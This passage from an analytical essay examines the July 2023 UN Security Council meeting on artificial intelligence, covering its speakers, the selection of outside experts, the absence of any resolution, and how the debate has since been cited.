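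Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, thought Guterres's speech was the best of the morning. He also reported that Paul Werbos, an American pioneer of neural networks, thought the discussion was far better than earlier UN meetings on the Global Digital Compact.

But Glenn objected that nobody had mentioned governments' own AI programmes, "as if just the private sector was the only developer". This is not literally true. Zhang described China's 2017 national AI plan, Vanessa Frazier of Malta said that "governmental and non-governmental actors" were racing to develop AI, and Harold Agyeman of Ghana wanted states to tell each other about their AI programmes.

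Glenn's broader point is sound because these were passing remarks. Zhang cited the Chinese plan as proof of responsible government, and no one asked what armies or intelligence agencies were building. Clark encouraged the omission by telling the Council that companies were the ones developing AI. A treaty that regulated only companies would leave out the developers with the most obvious military aims.

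Glenn also complained that no speaker had considered that criminals might develop advanced AI, since he believed cybercrime brought in several trillion dollars a year. Figures of that size usually estimate victims' total losses, including repairs and lost work, and the criminals receive far less. Criminals are more likely to misuse other people's models than to build their own.

### The choice of speakers

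Britain invited only two outside experts, a founder of an American company and a professor from a Chinese state academy, after first expecting two others. Both spoke by video. The selection was balanced between the two leading AI powers, but it favored people who build AI over those affected by it. Nobody spoke for civilians in a war where armies had used AI, for human rights groups or for researchers in poorer countries.

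*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) provides a standard for judging such choices, though it is about summits like the one at Bletchley Park. It considers a meeting legitimate if people generally regard it as fair, representative and authoritative. It counts both attendance and influence over agreements as part of participation, and recommends hearing from industry, technical experts, civil society and the Global South (the world's poorer regions).

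The Council clearly had authority, and its members, including three from Africa and two from Latin America, were more varied than its guests. But the 178 states outside the Council could not speak, so Clark could address it about AI while the governments of India, Canada and South Korea could not. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* suggests almost the reverse for talks on advanced AI, with a core group of countries making the agreements and companies attending as observers.

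Two experts cannot represent everyone, and Britain's decision to invite two was normal for the Council. Natorski lists two at its next formal meeting on AI, in December 2024, and two or three at the informal ones. Still, a third would have added perhaps ten minutes to a morning in which eighteen people spoke.

Council members can refuse a civil society speaker, and they did so eight days after the AI meeting, at a meeting on another subject. Three voted for the invitation and twelve abstained, according to the United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review* (2023). But Britain does not appear to have proposed a civil society speaker for the AI meeting. South Korea made the Council's September 2025 meeting on AI an open debate, which gave governments outside the Council a chance to speak.

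### No resolution and no statement

The Council adopted no resolution and issued no statement on AI in July 2023. Its three resolutions that month concerned the UN missions in Yemen and Haiti and sanctions relating to the Central African Republic. Its five press statements, which are informal and need every member's agreement, were about Cyprus, Colombia, Niger, and attacks in the Central African Republic and Pakistan. It issued no presidential statements, which are more formal than press statements.

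Britain had not proposed a text, so this was not a failed negotiation. According to the OWP, Cleverly told Al Jazeera afterwards that it was impossible to know what the most effective way to regulate AI would be. That was a good reason not to vote on rules, but a weaker one for not asking for a report or a date for another discussion, either of which would have helped the members find out.

The Council returned to AI at formal meetings in December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026.

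### How others have used the debate

People have since used the speeches as evidence of national policy. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023) lists Zhang's statement in a database of AI governance documents, which is reasonable because the statement sets out his government's position. But according to the entry, he recommended starting a Council study of AI in conflict, which can make a passing suggestion look like a formal proposal. In the meeting record, he said only that the Council "could conduct" such studies.

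Natorski lists the meeting in one line among UN activities on AI, noting "No voting" and "Two experts". He concludes that the UN's AI work as a whole has produced relatively few concrete results and commitments, and that the organisation is an additional layer beside smaller groups of countries. The Council's debate supports this judgement, since most of the practical measures members mentioned were already under way elsewhere.

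He also finds that international texts about AI repeat three ideas: AI begins a new era, its advance is inevitable, and it brings both promise and danger. He drew these ideas from agreed declarations rather than from this debate, but the speeches match them closely. Guterres called AI's speed and reach "utterly unprecedented", and Zhang called it a double-edged sword. Pérez Loose said the question could not be whether to support AI's development, because it would continue at breakneck speed anyway.

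The belief that AI's advance is inevitable may have had the most effect on the discussion, because it left the option of a pause almost unexamined. Zeng had signed the March 2023 call for a pause in giant AI experiments, but neither he nor anyone else asked the Council for one. Zhang came closest when he said that leading companies should avoid developing risky technologies that might have serious consequences.
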